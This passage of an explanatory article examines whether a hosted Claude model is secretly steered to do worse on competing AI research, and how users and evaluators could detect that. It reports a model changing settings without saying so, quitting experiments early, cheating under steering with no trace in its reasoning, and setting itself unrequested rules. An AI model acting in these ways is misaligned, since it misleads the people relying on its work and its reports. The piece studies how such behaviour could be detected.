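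The public evidence doesn't establish sabotage. Breunig had seen screenshots and second-hand accounts, but no full run records or repeatable experiments. He had seen Claude change several settings between experiments without saying so, which ruined the comparison. GPT and GLM models had done similar things, and written instructions to change one variable at a time largely fixed the problem. This suggests that an agent can spoil research without any hidden limit, by making too many decisions of its own.

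Benchmarks don't settle the matter either. Breunig points to a leaderboard for AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a model from another developer. The limits Anthropic had announced would likely produce such a gap, but a hidden limit could too.

Early stopping could also explain some complaints. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. To a user, a model that stops this early would look much like one that was holding back, though the figure alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5.2 stopped.

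### Why one bad answer proves little

Suppose an agent writes a training script that sets the learning rate ten times too low, and the resulting model barely improves. Steering may have made the agent skip a check that would have caught the error, but the script would be identical if training had left the agent with a weaker grasp of learning rates, or if it had made a mistake that any good model sometimes makes.

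A single mistake is weak evidence of steering. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model makes a serious error on 20% of such tasks normally and on 40% when steered. One error then doubles the odds that steering was on. If steering affects 0.03% of requests, the probability rises from 0.03% to 0.06%. If it affects 30% of an organisation's requests, the probability rises only to 46%. And if weaker skill would also produce errors 40% of the time, an error wouldn't help the user distinguish it from steering.

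Questioning the model doesn't solve this. Schirano reported that Claude would admit to a mistake without explaining it, but Breunig points out that models almost always apologise when a user is annoyed, even for good decisions. The model's written reasoning may not help either, since in some runs steering made Claude cheat without leaving any sign of it in the text.

Astropulse's comparison doesn't rule out that Gemini was simply better at that task, and a single pair of training runs can differ for many reasons. An audit by a rival model is also hard to interpret without a control, such as asking the same model to audit code that nobody suspects.

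### What could reveal a hidden limit

Users could look for a consistent drop by running many tasks of known difficulty. With the error rates above, they would need about 80 steered and 80 unsteered runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller drop would take far more runs.

A small drop in performance can be hard to detect from benchmark scores. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5's visible safeguards interrupted 20.9% of its runs, which Opus 4.8 then finished. Mythos 5's score comes from 445 runs. If Fable 5 had as many, and we treat the runs as independent, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 1,360 runs of each version. Testers can see the fallbacks to Opus 4.8, which are a likely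 cause of the drop, but if the limit were hidden, they would see only the slightly lower score.

A consistent drop still wouldn't identify the cause, because a skill limited in training would also give low scores every time. Comparing the served model with an unsteered copy of the same weights would separate the two, as would reliable records of every intervention on the served model:

| Cause of a bad result | Repeated tests | Unsteered copy of the same weights | Records of interventions |
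|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | Score stays at its usual level | Does no better | No entry |
| Skill limited in training | Score is low every time | Does no better | No entry, unless the records cover training |
| Steering that lowers effort | Score is low when steering is on | Does better | An entry with the direction and dose |

If the unsteered copy did better, that would show that steering had lowered performance, but not necessarily by reducing effort. Testers would also need to count honest attempts and checks in both versions. Another possibility is overcaution, which should appear in the unsteered copy too, and mostly on long tasks. Users can check for it more easily by following Arbus's advice to have Claude list the rules it has set itself and delete the unnecessary ones.

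Anyone with enough computing power can run an unsteered copy of a model with public weights and compare it with a company's hosted version. Claude's weights are not public, so only Anthropic and those it gives access to can make this comparison.

According to KIberblick, Anthropic's API returns a refusal labelled "frontier_llm" when it blocks a request for help with competing AI models, though harmless machine learning work can also trigger it. This gives users only a partial record, because the label appears only on refusals and a steered answer could look like any other. The absence of a refusal therefore doesn't show that the model was working normally.

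A fuller record would list which requests the developer altered, by what method and at what strength. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to keep the record honestly, unless an evaluator with internal access could check it. The evaluator could send requests through ordinary customer accounts, then run the same text through a copy of the weights with no interventions. If the served model and the copy gave clearly different next-token probabilities, something other than the weights would have changed the answer. This would directly test Anthropic's statement that it doesn't alter Fable 5.2's research abilities while serving the model.

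Recent agreements between AI companies and outside organizations might make such checks possible. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

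It isn't clear that either agreement covers interventions on the models that customers use. METR's access at Anthropic looks more promising, because some employees must be able to see what runs on the company's servers, but access similar to an employee's doesn't necessarily include those systems. At OpenAI, coverage would depend on the scope agreed with each assessor. An assessor who studied a model only before its release would miss a vector that the company added afterwards. A company might also redact the details of a safeguard because it considers them confidential.

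Evaluators with good access may also be answering other questions. In a report from early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The estimate helps in judging the pace of AI development, but a customer can't use it to check whether the model answering their requests is the one that evaluators tested.
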